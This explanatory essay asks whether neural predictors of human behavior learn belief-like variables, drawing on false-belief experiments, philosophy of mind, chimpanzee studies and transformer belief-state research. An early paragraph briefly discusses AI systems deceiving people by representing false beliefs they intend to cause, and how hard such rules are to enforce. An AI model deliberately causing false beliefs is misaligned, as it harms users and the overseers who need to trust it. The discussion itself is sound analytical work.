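# Whether learned predictive models of human behavior converge on belief-like variables

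## What would count as a belief-like variable

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Psychologists often study it with a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket, because she thinks the marble is still there. *"Theory of Mind" as a Mechanism of Selective Attention* (Leslie, 2000) describes a 1985 experiment by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith in which 85% of typically developing four-year-olds gave that answer. Three-year-olds typically point to the box.

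The story is a false-belief test in which an agent misses a change in the world, so predicting its behavior from the actual state of the world gives the wrong answer. Two features of the story can each vary in two ways, which gives four cases.

| Does Ann move the marble? | Does Sally watch? | Where the marble is | Where Sally will look | Guess from the marble's location alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
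| No | Yes | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| No | No | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Yes | Yes | Box | Box | Box |
| Yes | No | Box | Basket | Box (wrong) |

A system that tracks only the world fails only in the last row. The opposite rule, always naming the place where the marble started, does just as well overall, because it gets the last row right and fails only when Sally watches the move. When Surian and Leslie asked children where Sally would look *first*, the word might have steered them to the first hiding place, so the researchers added a version in which Sally stays and watches. In each version 83% of the children answered correctly, although the correct answers were opposite, so the children were not following this rule. Such rules are shortcuts, surface regularities that give the right answer on a test without the ability it is meant to measure.

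A slightly cleverer rule, naming the place where Sally last saw the marble, gets all four rows right. Someone who follows this rule may be attributing a belief to Sally or may only be remembering a location, and the table alone is not enough to tell which.

The same uncertainty arises for any predictor, meaning any system, learned or hand-built, that outputs probabilities for what a person or other agent will do or say next. Examples include an economist's equation for consumer choices and a language model, which is a neural network that learns to continue text. Many predictors use latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that help explain the data. Sally's belief is a latent variable that people use to predict what she will do, and a system trained on examples of her behavior might learn the same variable or something else.

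What counts as a belief-like variable matters for enforcing rules against deception, which commonly forbid causing false beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that to mislead someone on purpose, a deceiver has to represent the false belief the other person is meant to form. If an AI system predicts people without any variable that corresponds to their beliefs, a rule against causing false beliefs cannot refer to anything inside the system, and anyone enforcing it would have to look at the system's effects on people instead.

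### Sally's belief and the predictor's own estimate

An attributed belief is what a predictor represents another agent as taking to be true, which may differ from what the predictor takes to be true. Suppose a neighbour looks through the window and sees Ann move the marble from the basket to the box, so she is certain that it is in the box. She also heard a floorboard creak and thinks there is a 30% chance that Sally was peeping round the door. She therefore gives a 70% chance that Sally will go to the basket and a 30% chance that she will go to the box.

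The neighbour has one estimate of where the marble is and another of what Sally believes, and she is unsure only about the second. Sally herself is certain, whichever belief she holds. A network's output of 70% and 30% could reflect the same uncertainty about Sally's belief, uncertainty about where the marble is, or a prediction that Sally herself is unsure. The output alone would be the same in each case.

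A predictor's predictive state is its probability distribution over the hidden states of whatever produces its data. Some papers call this a "belief state", which is also confusing because the belief is the predictor's own. Finding a predictive state in a network does not yet show that some part of it represents Sally's view of the marble.

Researchers can design experiments in which what an agent could know differs from what is true. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), a neural network predicts how artificial agents will move through small grid mazes. The network receives the whole maze as input, while many of the agents see only a window around themselves, and objects sometimes swap places outside that window. To predict such an agent well, the network has to distinguish what is on the grid from what the agent could know about it, and its designers gave it no rule for doing so.

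*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that a language model's internal state counts as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subject matters, and used by the model in producing its output. Accuracy makes sense as a standard for the model's own beliefs, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. But when the model represents another person's belief, the representation has to match what that person believes, whether or not it is true. A representation of Sally's belief that always agreed with the world would be wrong whenever her belief was false.

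### Six criteria

A belief-like variable is a latent variable that meets the following conditions.

1. It belongs to one agent. Sally and Ann can have different values for the location of the same marble.
2. It follows what that agent could learn. It changes when Sally sees or hears something relevant, and stays put when things change behind her back.
3. It can differ from reality, as the predictor takes reality to be.
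4. It combines with the agent's goals to yield predictions.
5. It serves many kinds of action. The value that predicts where Sally walks also predicts what she will say if someone asks her.
6. The predictor uses it. If the value changes, the predictions change accordingly.

The most famous of these criteria is that the variable can differ from reality, but this is weak evidence on its own. Zaitchik devised a test in which a child takes an instant photograph of a toy cat on a chair, the experimenter lays the picture face down and moves the cat to a bed, and the child has to say where the cat is in the photograph. The photograph is out of date, like Sally's belief in the false-belief test. When Leslie and Thaiss gave both kinds of test to the same children, autistic children did almost perfectly on photographs and poorly on false beliefs, while typically developing four-year-olds did about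 equally well on both. Leslie takes this as evidence for a dedicated mechanism for thinking about minds, but psychologists who think children build up a theory of the mind disagree. Whichever side is right, keeping an out-of-date record is different from attributing a belief to someone who has desires and acts on them.

Pretence, like false belief, departs from reality. A mother who talks into a banana is treating it as a telephone, but she is not mistaken. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes the two on the grounds that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas imagining is not held to a standard of truth. Under the criteria, Sally's belief about the marble should change once she sees the empty basket, while the mother can keep pretending even though she sees the banana.

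The condition about goals has a long history in philosophy. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that many of those who define belief by how it disposes a person to act hold that one cannot specify what a belief does without mentioning desires. Leslie and Polizzi turned this idea into an experiment. Sally has to put a fish in either a box or a basket. A sick kitten is in the basket, and she wants to keep the fish away from it because eating the fish might make it worse. The kitten then moves to the box without Sally's knowledge. She still thinks it is in the basket, so she will put the fish in the box, where the kitten now is. The rule that got every row of the table right goes by where Sally last saw the thing, so here it wrongly predicts the basket, because it does not include what she wants.

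Among four-year-olds who had passed the ordinary false-belief test, 15 of 16 correctly predicted where the fish would go when Sally's belief was true, but only 38% did when it was false. Every child who failed had just correctly answered a question about what Sally thought, so the children had the attributed belief available but did not manage to use it in the prediction. In a later experiment, Polizzi and Leslie asked where Sally would go *first*, and 81% succeeded. That such a small change of wording brought out the ability is a reason not to read too much into failures.

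The gap between having information and using it is even wider for neural networks, because researchers can find a great deal of information inside them. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen variable from these activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

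A successful probe shows that activations carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire (an old example repeated in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024). That information may not be what the researcher had in mind. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true. The probes scored above 80% on a set of common facts, but the score fell to between 40% and 60% when the two added negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Probes for attributed beliefs can fail in more ways. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding the right concepts active in a system doesn't show how they combine or what attitude the system takes to the result. A network with *Sally*, *marble* and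 *basket* active might be representing that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, that she wants it there, or that it is there.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore sets three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it. With attributed beliefs, the last condition concerns the predictor's errors about Sally, which are easy to confuse with Sally's own errors about the marble. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this condition, and Herrmann and Levinstein find it redundant for their purposes because testing for use already involves changing the represented value and observing the effect. It seems redundant here too, so the list above has no separate entry for it. If researchers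 make a network wrong about Sally and it then wrongly predicts where she will go, they have shown both use and the possibility of error.

### Beliefs that come in degrees

Most of these examples treat belief as something like a sentence. Leslie divides an attribution into an agent, an attitude, the thing in the world that the attitude is about, and a content. For example, Sally believes, of the marble, "it is in the basket". But people also have degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences, and many models of human choice contain only numbers.

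Suppose a gambler plays a slot machine that pays out one time in four. A simple model assigns her an estimate of the payout rate and, after each pull, moves that estimate a fifth of the way towards the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If her estimate starts at 0.5, a loss lowers it to 0.4 and a win then raises it to 0.52. The estimate belongs to her, follows what she has seen, and is far from the true rate of 0.25, so it meets the first three criteria. It also meets the last one, because the model uses it to predict her next pull.

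The other two criteria depend on how the model is built and what data it is fitted to. If the model keeps her estimate of how often the machine pays separate from how much she wants to win, it can combine the estimate with different goals and predict what she would do if she were trying to lose. It can't do this if a single number blends how often the machine pays with how much she enjoys it. A model fitted only to lever pulls also leaves open whether the same number would predict what she tells a friend about the machine or how much she would pay to keep her seat.

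A sentence-like belief has the opposite profile. It can combine with any goal and guide any action, including speech, and it clearly belongs to someone and can be false. But "the marble is in the basket" does not show how confident Sally is. A stored sentence also meets the second criterion only if the predictor has some way of updating it when Sally learns something. The format does not determine whether the predictor uses the sentence. Both formats have an equal claim to be called beliefs, and a search for one could easily miss the other.

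### What a learned predictor might turn out to contain

A predictor could get every row of the table right under any of four outcomes. In one, it may contain a belief variable that meets all six criteria and represents facts at roughly the level of detail people use in conversation, such as where a marble is.

A predictive model may keep belief in an altered form. The variable might be graded throughout, or more like a map than a set of sentences. Chalmers counts map-like states among his "generalized propositional attitudes", and he expects that familiar categories such as belief may need refining to explain AI systems. Or belief might be one use of a more general mechanism for representing different versions of the world separately, which would also handle what a photograph or an old map shows and how the furniture was arranged last week. An intervention could test this: if disabling whatever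 the model uses to track false beliefs also made it answer questions about photographs incorrectly, the mechanism would not be specific to minds.

A model might also use different variables for different tasks, one for marbles in stories and another for slot machines, with little in common. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a language model might track truth separately in different domains, and they cite weak evidence for this. In one study, the activation pattern that marked true statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated statements. Researchers who tested a single task would find a belief-like variable but would not learn that the model used it only for that task.

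Alternatively, the predictor may replace belief, predicting people at least as well as folk psychology does but with variables that fail the criteria. Eliminative materialists, who hold that beliefs as ordinarily conceived do not exist, would expect this kind of result from a mature science of the mind. It would not automatically follow that Sally has no beliefs. On Dennett's view, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes, a believer is anything whose behaviour one can predict well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Sally would still pass that test even if another model could predict her behaviour without belief-like variables.

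## Whether accurate prediction requires positing beliefs

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gave the classic argument for expecting a mature science to do without beliefs. He starts from the claim that folk psychology is a theory, and so can turn out to be false. People apply its laws all the time but seldom state them. One law is roughly that if someone wants an outcome, believes that an action will bring it about and can perform that action, she will perform it unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way of getting what she wants. Churchland points out that laws of physics have the same form. Physicists describe a body by numbers, such as its mass and the force on it, and use arithmetic to work out its acceleration, while people using folk psychology describe a person by propositions, such as "the marble is in the basket", and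 use logic to work out what she will do.

Churchland thinks folk psychology is probably false. He argues that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, differences in intelligence, or how someone catches a ball while running. It treats learning as storing and rearranging beliefs, but infants have to learn how to do that too, so some learning must work differently. People once explained the wind by its anger and the river by its generosity, but now explain only people and the higher animals this way. Even there, Churchland thinks, we do hardly better than Sophocles did. Chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience also fit together, but beliefs and desires have no obvious place among them.

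Many philosophers reply that belief is a functional state, defined by its role between perception and action rather than by its physical makeup. On this view, no discovery about neurons could displace beliefs. Churchland answers that alchemists could have defended their theory the same way. They held that a spirit called "mercury" made metals shine and melt. When chemistry came along, an alchemist could have insisted that being "ensouled by mercury" was only ever the functional state of being disposed to shine, to melt when heated and so on, and that chemists were describing a different level of reality. This defense could have saved any theory, however bad. The six criteria for a belief-like variable are also functional, so they would be open to the same objection if no predictor could fail them, but a predictor can.

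Most of the failures Churchland lists, however, concern how the mind works, and he grants that ordinary people predict one another with remarkable success. Folk psychology's inability to explain sleep is a good reason to expect a better theory of the brain to differ from it, but a much weaker reason to expect that theory to predict where Sally will look without anything that plays the role of her belief.

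### Dennett's Martians

Daniel Dennett's "True Believers" (quoted at length in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*) takes up Robert Nozick's suggestion of a predictor that does not use beliefs. In the thought experiment, Martians know physics so well that they can track every particle on Wall Street and calculate the closing Dow Jones average days ahead, without treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. If they can predict us perfectly this way, then perhaps our beliefs are only a convenience for observers who can't make the same predictions from physics.

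Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he places the order. But he could have used other fingers or other words, or another broker could have made the call, without changing what the market did next. All these possible orders share a pattern that is visible only to someone who describes people by their beliefs and desires.

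He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and say, in effect, that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction but has to calculate a great many other things, including that the car will brake at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision.

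Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used the mathematics of compression to make the idea of a pattern more exact. A picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. It contains a real pattern if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it. In one of his examples, the picture is a row of five black bars with some of the dots flipped at random. Describing the bars takes only a few bits, and the rest of the message specifies which dots are flipped. If each dot has a one in ten chance of being flipped, the best possible code needs about 420 bits for these exceptions. At one in four it needs about 730. At one in two it needs all 900, and no pattern remains. A pattern can therefore be real and still have many exceptions, which is how Dennett thinks of belief. For example, anyone can predict that a person will duck if you throw a brick at him, even though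 people occasionally don't.

Positing beliefs and goals can greatly reduce the calculation needed to predict a system. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its neighbors are on. Mathematicians have proved that these cells can in principle form a computer, which could play chess. An observer who knows the rule can predict the grid perfectly by calculating trillions of cells through many thousands of steps. An observer who realizes that the grid is playing chess can predict its next move by working out a good move in her head, though she may be wrong if the program plays badly or stray debris hits the machine.

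All of this supports the claim that predicting people from their beliefs takes little computation, but it doesn't show that a predictor has to use beliefs. A Martian with enough computing power could simulate the physics again with the broker using his other hand, or with a different broker, and predict the market correctly each time, though he would lack a short explanation of why the answers agree. Dennett grants in a footnote that predictions from physics beat predictions from beliefs, but that they usually take too much computation to be practical. He answers Churchland on the same grounds. A description of every neuron would predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but nobody will switch to it if it is nearly as long as the dot-by-dot list. He admits that a better general-purpose system than belief is possible, but offers to bet against it.

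The argument that positing beliefs saves resources therefore depends on how many resources the predictor has. A large neural network has far fewer than the Martians, but it can store far more detail than a person consciously considers, so the most efficient method for Mrs Gardner's neighbors may not be the most efficient for the network.

Different predictors may also fail to settle on the same variables. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who bet on what Ella will do. Each attributes a somewhat different set of beliefs and desires to her and treats his own mistakes as noise. They agree most of the time. When they disagree, sometimes one wins and sometimes the other, with no regularity that either could use to improve. They can even disagree about whether Ella will kill herself, and both can still predict her behaviour well in the long run. Dennett holds that there may be no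 further fact about which set of beliefs is really hers. If he is right, the pressure to compress could lead two networks to different but equally good sets of variables, both recognisable as beliefs.

Dennett and Churchland also both suspect that beliefs seem as definite as sentences because people report them in words, which are discrete. Churchland compares a spoken sentence to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. A network trained only on what people write would learn from the projection, while one trained on how they move and choose would get information that the projection leaves out. The two networks might learn different variables even if the same states of mind produced both sets of data.

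### Predicting people who make mistakes

Dennett calls predicting a system's behavior from its beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". In his early accounts, the predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has perceived, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then assumes it will do whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an older essay reprinted in his collected papers, objects that people are not rational in this way and that we do not predict them as if they were.

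When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, Stich's first thought is that the boy is not yet good at mental arithmetic. Someone who insisted that the boy was rational would have to suppose that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is trying to steal two cents. In another of Stich's cases, a safety engineer called Oscar fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. The data on his desk logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would take as a sign of danger, but showing this required a theorem that a mathematician proved only six months after the accident. We excuse Oscar because he had no way of believing every consequence of his data, as an ideally rational person would have.

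Dennett could say that natural selection makes animals believe mostly true things and reason mostly well. Stich thinks selection favors useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids all similar-looking food as poisonous will have many false beliefs, but may do very well if it has plenty else to eat. Dennett could also start by assuming perfect rationality and then correct for particular weaknesses, such as a poor memory. Stich prefers this option but sees no need to start from perfect rationality. He thinks we attribute beliefs by comparing others with ourselves. When we say that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, we mean that she is in a state like the one that would lead us to say the marble is in the basket. This explains why we can easily describe the beliefs of people who make mistakes we might make ourselves, but give up when someone's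 reasoning is bizarre.

Stich's examples seriously weaken the assumption of rationality but do much less to weaken the case for belief. A belief-like variable has to combine with goals to yield predictions, but the criteria don't require it to do so rationally. A predictor could attribute to the boy the belief that a quarter is worth 25 cents, together with a certain chance of getting the subtraction wrong. This makes the description longer, and if people's errors were so varied that the predictor needed a separate rule for almost every case, positing beliefs would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

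Stich also rejects Dennett's view that attributing beliefs to a person implies nothing about what goes on inside them. Dennett imagined two robots that act just as a woman called Mary does. One copies her mental processes and the other runs a quite different program. Attributing Mary's beliefs to each robot predicts its actions equally well, although the second may hesitate in different places and make different slips. Stich thinks that beliefs, as people ordinarily conceive of them, are internal states that cause behavior, so brain science could show that there are none. On either view, if a predictor does well by attributing beliefs to people, this shows that their actions fit those beliefs, but not how their minds produce the actions.

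### One variable or many links

Researchers who study animals have argued about economy by counting the links a predictor needs. Suppose Sally has four possible sources of news that the marble has moved: the sight of Ann moving it, the sound of it dropping into the box, a note or a phone call. Suppose also that the news can affect six of her actions, such as where she walks, where she points and what she tells a friend. A predictor that connects each source directly to each action needs 4 × 6 = 24 links. If all four sources instead feed one variable, and that variable feeds each action, 4 + 6 = 10 links are enough. Psychologists call a variable in this position an intervening variable.

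With n sources and m actions, the direct scheme needs nm links and the scheme with one intervening variable needs n + m, so the variable saves nm − (n + m) links. With two sources and two actions, both schemes need four links. With only one source, the variable adds a link. The saving grows as the numbers of sources and actions increase. If Sally acquires a fifth source, say a security camera, the direct scheme needs six new links, one for each action, and the other scheme needs one. Once a predictor with the intervening variable learns how the camera affects where Sally walks, it can also predict what she will say after looking at the camera, without any data on what she says in that situation.

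Using one variable saves links only if the influences really pass through it. Suppose that each link has a strength. The ten links can reproduce the 24 only if the strength of every direct link equals the source's effect on the variable multiplied by the variable's effect on the action. So if seeing the move changes where Sally walks twice as much as reading the note does, it must also change what she says twice as much. Now suppose that Ann phones Sally with the news and makes her promise to keep it secret. Sally will walk to the box but tell her friend that the marble is in the basket. The phone call now affects what she says by a second route. A predictor can handle this by adding a variable for the promise, but each added variable needs its own links, and enough of them would cancel the saving. The definition of a natural latent, which is central to one version of the natural abstraction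 hypothesis, also requires a latent variable to account for everything its effects have in common.

As Andrews (2016) recounts in *Snipping or Editing?*, Whiten, and later Tomasello and Call, appealed to this kind of unity to argue that chimpanzees attribute mental states to one another. In experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one entered a room from opposite sides. Some of the food was visible to both, and some only to the subordinate. The subordinate usually avoided food that the dominant could see or had seen someone hide, and went for food that the dominant had not seen. A single ability to tell what others see might explain this and many similar results, which would otherwise require a separate rule for each situation.

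The sceptics, led by Povinelli, also appeal to simplicity. A chimpanzee that attributes mental states has to start from the same postures, head movements and barriers as one that only reads behavior, and must then infer what the other sees. A model without that step is simpler in that it has fewer variables, although the model their opponents favor has fewer links. Halina reports that the sceptics also hold that the usual experiments could not, even in principle, rule out reasoning from observable regularities alone. Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling...*, note that after decades of work researchers hardly agree even on what it would mean for an animal without language to understand a mental state.

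*Black box inference* (1998), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, proposes a general procedure for testing a model with an intervening variable against a model without one. In a more recent version, which Andrews describes, Sober combines two tasks by Melis and colleagues. Chimpanzees that could steal food from a competitor through a clear tunnel or an opaque one mostly chose the opaque tunnel, and chimpanzees that could use a noisy trapdoor or a quiet one mostly chose the quiet one. An animal might have learned these preferences separately, in which case success on one task should not predict success on the other once researchers account for everything the two tasks visibly have in common. But if both preferences depend on one variable, such as whether the competitor will notice, an animal that gets one choice right should still be more likely to get the other right.

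Andrews doubts that Sober's test would settle the question, because a behavior-reader could also have a unifying variable and so pass the test. It might group hiding behind a rock with keeping quiet as ways of not being *detected*. Litmus paper detects acid without having a mind, so an animal could understand detection without thinking about minds. Andrews (2005) had already written that chimpanzees evidently use categories to organise behavior, and that the disagreement is over whether any of those categories are psychological. Her objection also applies to an experiment that Heyes proposed, in which a chimpanzee tries on red goggles that it can see through and blue ones that it cannot, and then chooses whether to beg from a person wearing the red pair or one wearing the blue. If it avoids the person in blue goggles, it may have understood that she can't see, or only that people in blue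 goggles can't *do* things.

Penn and Povinelli concede, in a passage that Andrews quotes, that an animal posits a mental-state variable if it treats behaviors that look different, but result from the same cognitive state, as instances of one abstract class. This comes close to defining the variable by its function, which seems the right approach for learned predictors. By that standard, "detection" does only part of what belief does. It records that the competitor has missed something, but a false-belief test requires the predictor to represent what Sally wrongly believes. A variable that recorded the last location each agent had detected, and that combined with the agent's goals to predict both movement and speech, would be much harder to distinguish from belief.

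### Histories with different futures

Arguments that positing beliefs makes prediction more efficient may not apply to a predictor with capacity to spare. Computational mechanics, a mathematical theory that began with the study of prediction in chaotic systems, offers an argument that applies to any predictor that does as well as possible, regardless of its capacity.

If two histories, each containing everything a predictor has observed so far, give different probabilities to some sequence of future events, then the best possible predictor must be in different internal states after them. If it were in the same state after both, it would make the same predictions in both cases for as long as it went on observing the same things. But because the probabilities of the sequence differ, the correct probabilities for the next event must differ at some point along it, and there the predictor would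 get at least one of them wrong. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trace the result to Shalizi and Crutchfield.

The same reasoning applies to the two cases in which Ann moves the marble, one with Sally watching and one with Sally out. Both end with the marble in the box and Sally in the room, but Sally will look in the box in the first case and in the basket in the second. The best possible predictor therefore has to keep some information about what Sally saw, as the network in *Machine Theory of Mind* had to do for its agents.

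How much a predictor loses by ignoring the difference depends on how often the difference matters. One can score a prediction by how surprising the outcome was, in bits. The score is 0 if the predictor was certain and right, and 1 if it gave the outcome a 50% chance. If Sally misses the move half the time, a predictor that merges the two histories can do no better than 50–50, and it loses 1 bit each time she looks for the marble. If she misses the move one time in ten, the average loss is about 0.47 bits, and if she misses it one time in a thousand, about 0.011 bits. If false beliefs rarely affect what people do in the training data, ignoring them adds very little to a network's loss.

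The theory also gives a rule for how the predictor should change its mind. Suppose that something with hidden states produces the data, and let η be the row of probabilities that the predictor assigns to those states. This row is its predictive state. For each possible observation x there is a table Tₓ. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting from state i, produces x and moves to state j. After observing x, the new predictive state is

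η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

The neighbour in the earlier example thinks there is a 70% chance that Sally believes the marble is in the basket and a 30% chance that she believes it is in the box. These two possible beliefs are the hidden states. The neighbour then sees Sally glance at the box. Suppose she would do this 10% of the time if she believed the marble was in the basket and 60% of the time if she believed it was in the box, and that glancing does not change her belief. Multiplying the initial probability of each belief by the chance of a glance under that belief gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the basket and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the box. Dividing each by their sum, 0.25, gives 0.28 and 0.72. The neighbour is now 72% confident that Sally believes the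 marble is in the box.

A predictor may also have to preserve differences that don't affect its next prediction. Shai and colleagues illustrate predictive states with a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Suppose a predictor's input starts at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the next must be the random one, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they are 1 and 0, the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the 0 could be either the random digit or the fixed one. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would predict the next digit just as well, but the one after it less well. Similarly, Sally might come back, take off her coat and sit down exactly as she would have if she had seen the marble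 move, and only later look for it.

### Predictive states inside small transformers

Shai and colleagues looked for predictive states inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer updates by adding its results. The researchers trained small transformers to predict sequences of symbols from processes whose hidden states they knew, so they could calculate exactly what predictive state an ideal observer would be in after each sequence.

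One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the symbols A, B and C. An ideal observer's predictive state consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state. Because they sum to 1, each predictive state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and together these points form a fractal. The network's training data did not include the hidden states or the triangle. The researchers recorded the network's 64 final-layer activations after each sequence and used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice through them that best matched the ideal observer's predictive states. The slice contained a close copy of the fractal.

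Linear regression can find spurious matches when there are many numbers to choose from, so the researchers ran several checks. The figure was absent early in training and emerged gradually. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the predictive states, so that each sequence was paired with the wrong one, the regression put every point near the middle of the triangle.

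In Mess3, different predictive states also imply different probabilities for the next symbol, so the network might have been representing only those probabilities. The researchers checked this with a second process, RRXOR, which repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. An ideal observer of RRXOR passes through 36 predictive states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The researchers measured how far apart the network placed each pair of states. The true distances between predictive states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while differences in next-bit probabilities accounted for only 31%. Some agreement with the true distances was expected, because the researchers had fitted the regression to the true predictive states. The 31% figure is more informative, because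 it means that the network kept distinctions that don't help predict the next bit.

Where a network stores this information matters when probing it for beliefs. In the RRXOR network, the researchers could not recover the 36 states from the final layer or any other single layer, only from the activations of all the layers combined. This makes sense because the final layer needs only enough information to predict the next bit and can drop the rest. If a language model keeps track of what Sally thinks for use several sentences later, a researcher who probes only the last layer could miss it.

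The researchers say they did not test whether the networks update their predictive states by anything like Bayes' rule. They also report no interventions on the activations, so their experiments do not test the sixth criterion, use.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires a distinction between the two histories in which Ann moves the marble, and any variable that makes the distinction is enough. It could be "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" or "the last place where Sally saw the marble". The two predict equally well as long as the people in the data learn where things are only by seeing them. If someone phones Sally to tell her the marble has moved, only the first variable changes, so the predictions differ. Whether a network learns the first, more general variable therefore depends on whether its training data include enough cases in which people learn where things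 are without seeing them.

Hidden states do not help in choosing between them. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of hidden states can generate exactly the same data. The data do determine the set of distinct futures, but they do not label anything in that set as a "belief". The theorem also does not require a predictor to merge histories that have the same future. A predictor with a perfect memory could satisfy the theorem trivially by storing every history, without any variable that stood for Sally's belief. The pressure to merge histories comes from limited capacity, so the case for merging rests again on the argument from economy.

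Even a predictor that merged as many histories as the theorem allows would represent more than belief. Sally will walk to the box whether she saw the marble move or read about it in a note. But she will answer differently if asked how she knows, so the two histories have different futures and the predictor must keep them separate. Her belief would be at most one component of a complete predictive state, which would also include how she found out, her mood, the weather and everything else that affects what happens next. The theorem does not guarantee that this component is stored separately, in a form that a researcher could read or change on its own.

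The theorem is also harder to apply to transformers, because the argument about internal states applies most directly to a network that carries only its current state from one moment to the next. A transformer can look back at earlier parts of the text, and Shai and colleagues describe the implication for such networks as much less obvious, a hypothesis that their experiments support. They cite a hackathon project in which Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which do carry a state forward. They also cite one in which Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted RRXOR perfectly, although linear regression could not recover the predictive states from it. So a network can predict perfectly while holding the necessary information in a format that the usual tools would miss. The linear format in trained networks is an empirical finding that might not hold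 elsewhere.

Scale is another obstacle. The processes in these experiments have three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Ordinary language would have far more hidden states than any residual stream has activations, so a language model that represented predictive states would have to compress them and lose some information. Shai and colleagues leave open which information it would lose. If training works mainly by reducing average error, the calculation about Sally suggests that distinctions which seldom matter would be among the first lost. A model trained on novels, whose plots often depend on false beliefs, might still represent those beliefs, while one trained on routine purchases might not.

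The hidden states in these experiments belonged to a machine for producing symbols, so there were no beliefs for the network to track. Shai and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the writing of many users would have to infer from the text so far which kind of user it was dealing with and what state that user was in. The user's beliefs could be part of that state, but only to the extent that they affect what the user writes next. If Sally wrongly thinks the marble is in the basket but never looks for it, mentions it or does anything else because of that belief, she will behave just as she would have if she had seen the marble moved, so even a perfect predictor of her behavior can ignore what she thinks.

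## The natural abstraction hypothesis applied to belief

Two predictors can make identical forecasts of what a person will do while using quite different variables, so accurate forecasts alone don't show that either one represents the person's beliefs. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts from the same world. If this is true and belief is one of those concepts, a network that learns to predict people should learn something like it.

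John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Part of the hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, only a small amount of information about the system matters to things far away. An oak's height and location make a difference to someone across the field, but the exact positions of its molecules make no noticeable difference, because the random motion of the air in between hides their effects. Wentworth adds that these short summaries of systems are the concepts people ordinarily use, such as "tree", and that a wide variety of other minds will learn approximately the same ones.

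Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Human behavior might have a short summary that isn't belief, as Churchland expects. Or belief might be a good summary, and the one people use, while networks find another that works equally well. In the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader accepts that useful summaries exist but doubts that each phenomenon has only one, since rival schools of scientists often describe the same thing differently. Dennett's Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs to Ella but predict her behavior equally well, would fit this weaker version of the hypothesis.

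The claim about the world looks plausible in Sally's case. Whether she thinks the marble is in the basket affects where she walks, what she tells Ann and what Ann does next, but the exact set of neurons firing in Sally's brain at a given moment hardly affects Ann across the room.

### How confident Wentworth is, and about what

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power, including neural networks, would end up with a "simple embedding" of human values. A concept has a simple embedding in a network if, for example, a single neuron or a single direction in the activations responds to it. Wentworth points out that researchers have already found simple embeddings of trees in some networks.

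He later described the claim differently, writing that he had thought the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, were likely to be natural abstractions. The 70% was his probability that both this claim and the hypothesis itself were true, and he had since raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. For example, two people can share the concept of liberty and both care about it, but disagree about how much safety to give up for it.

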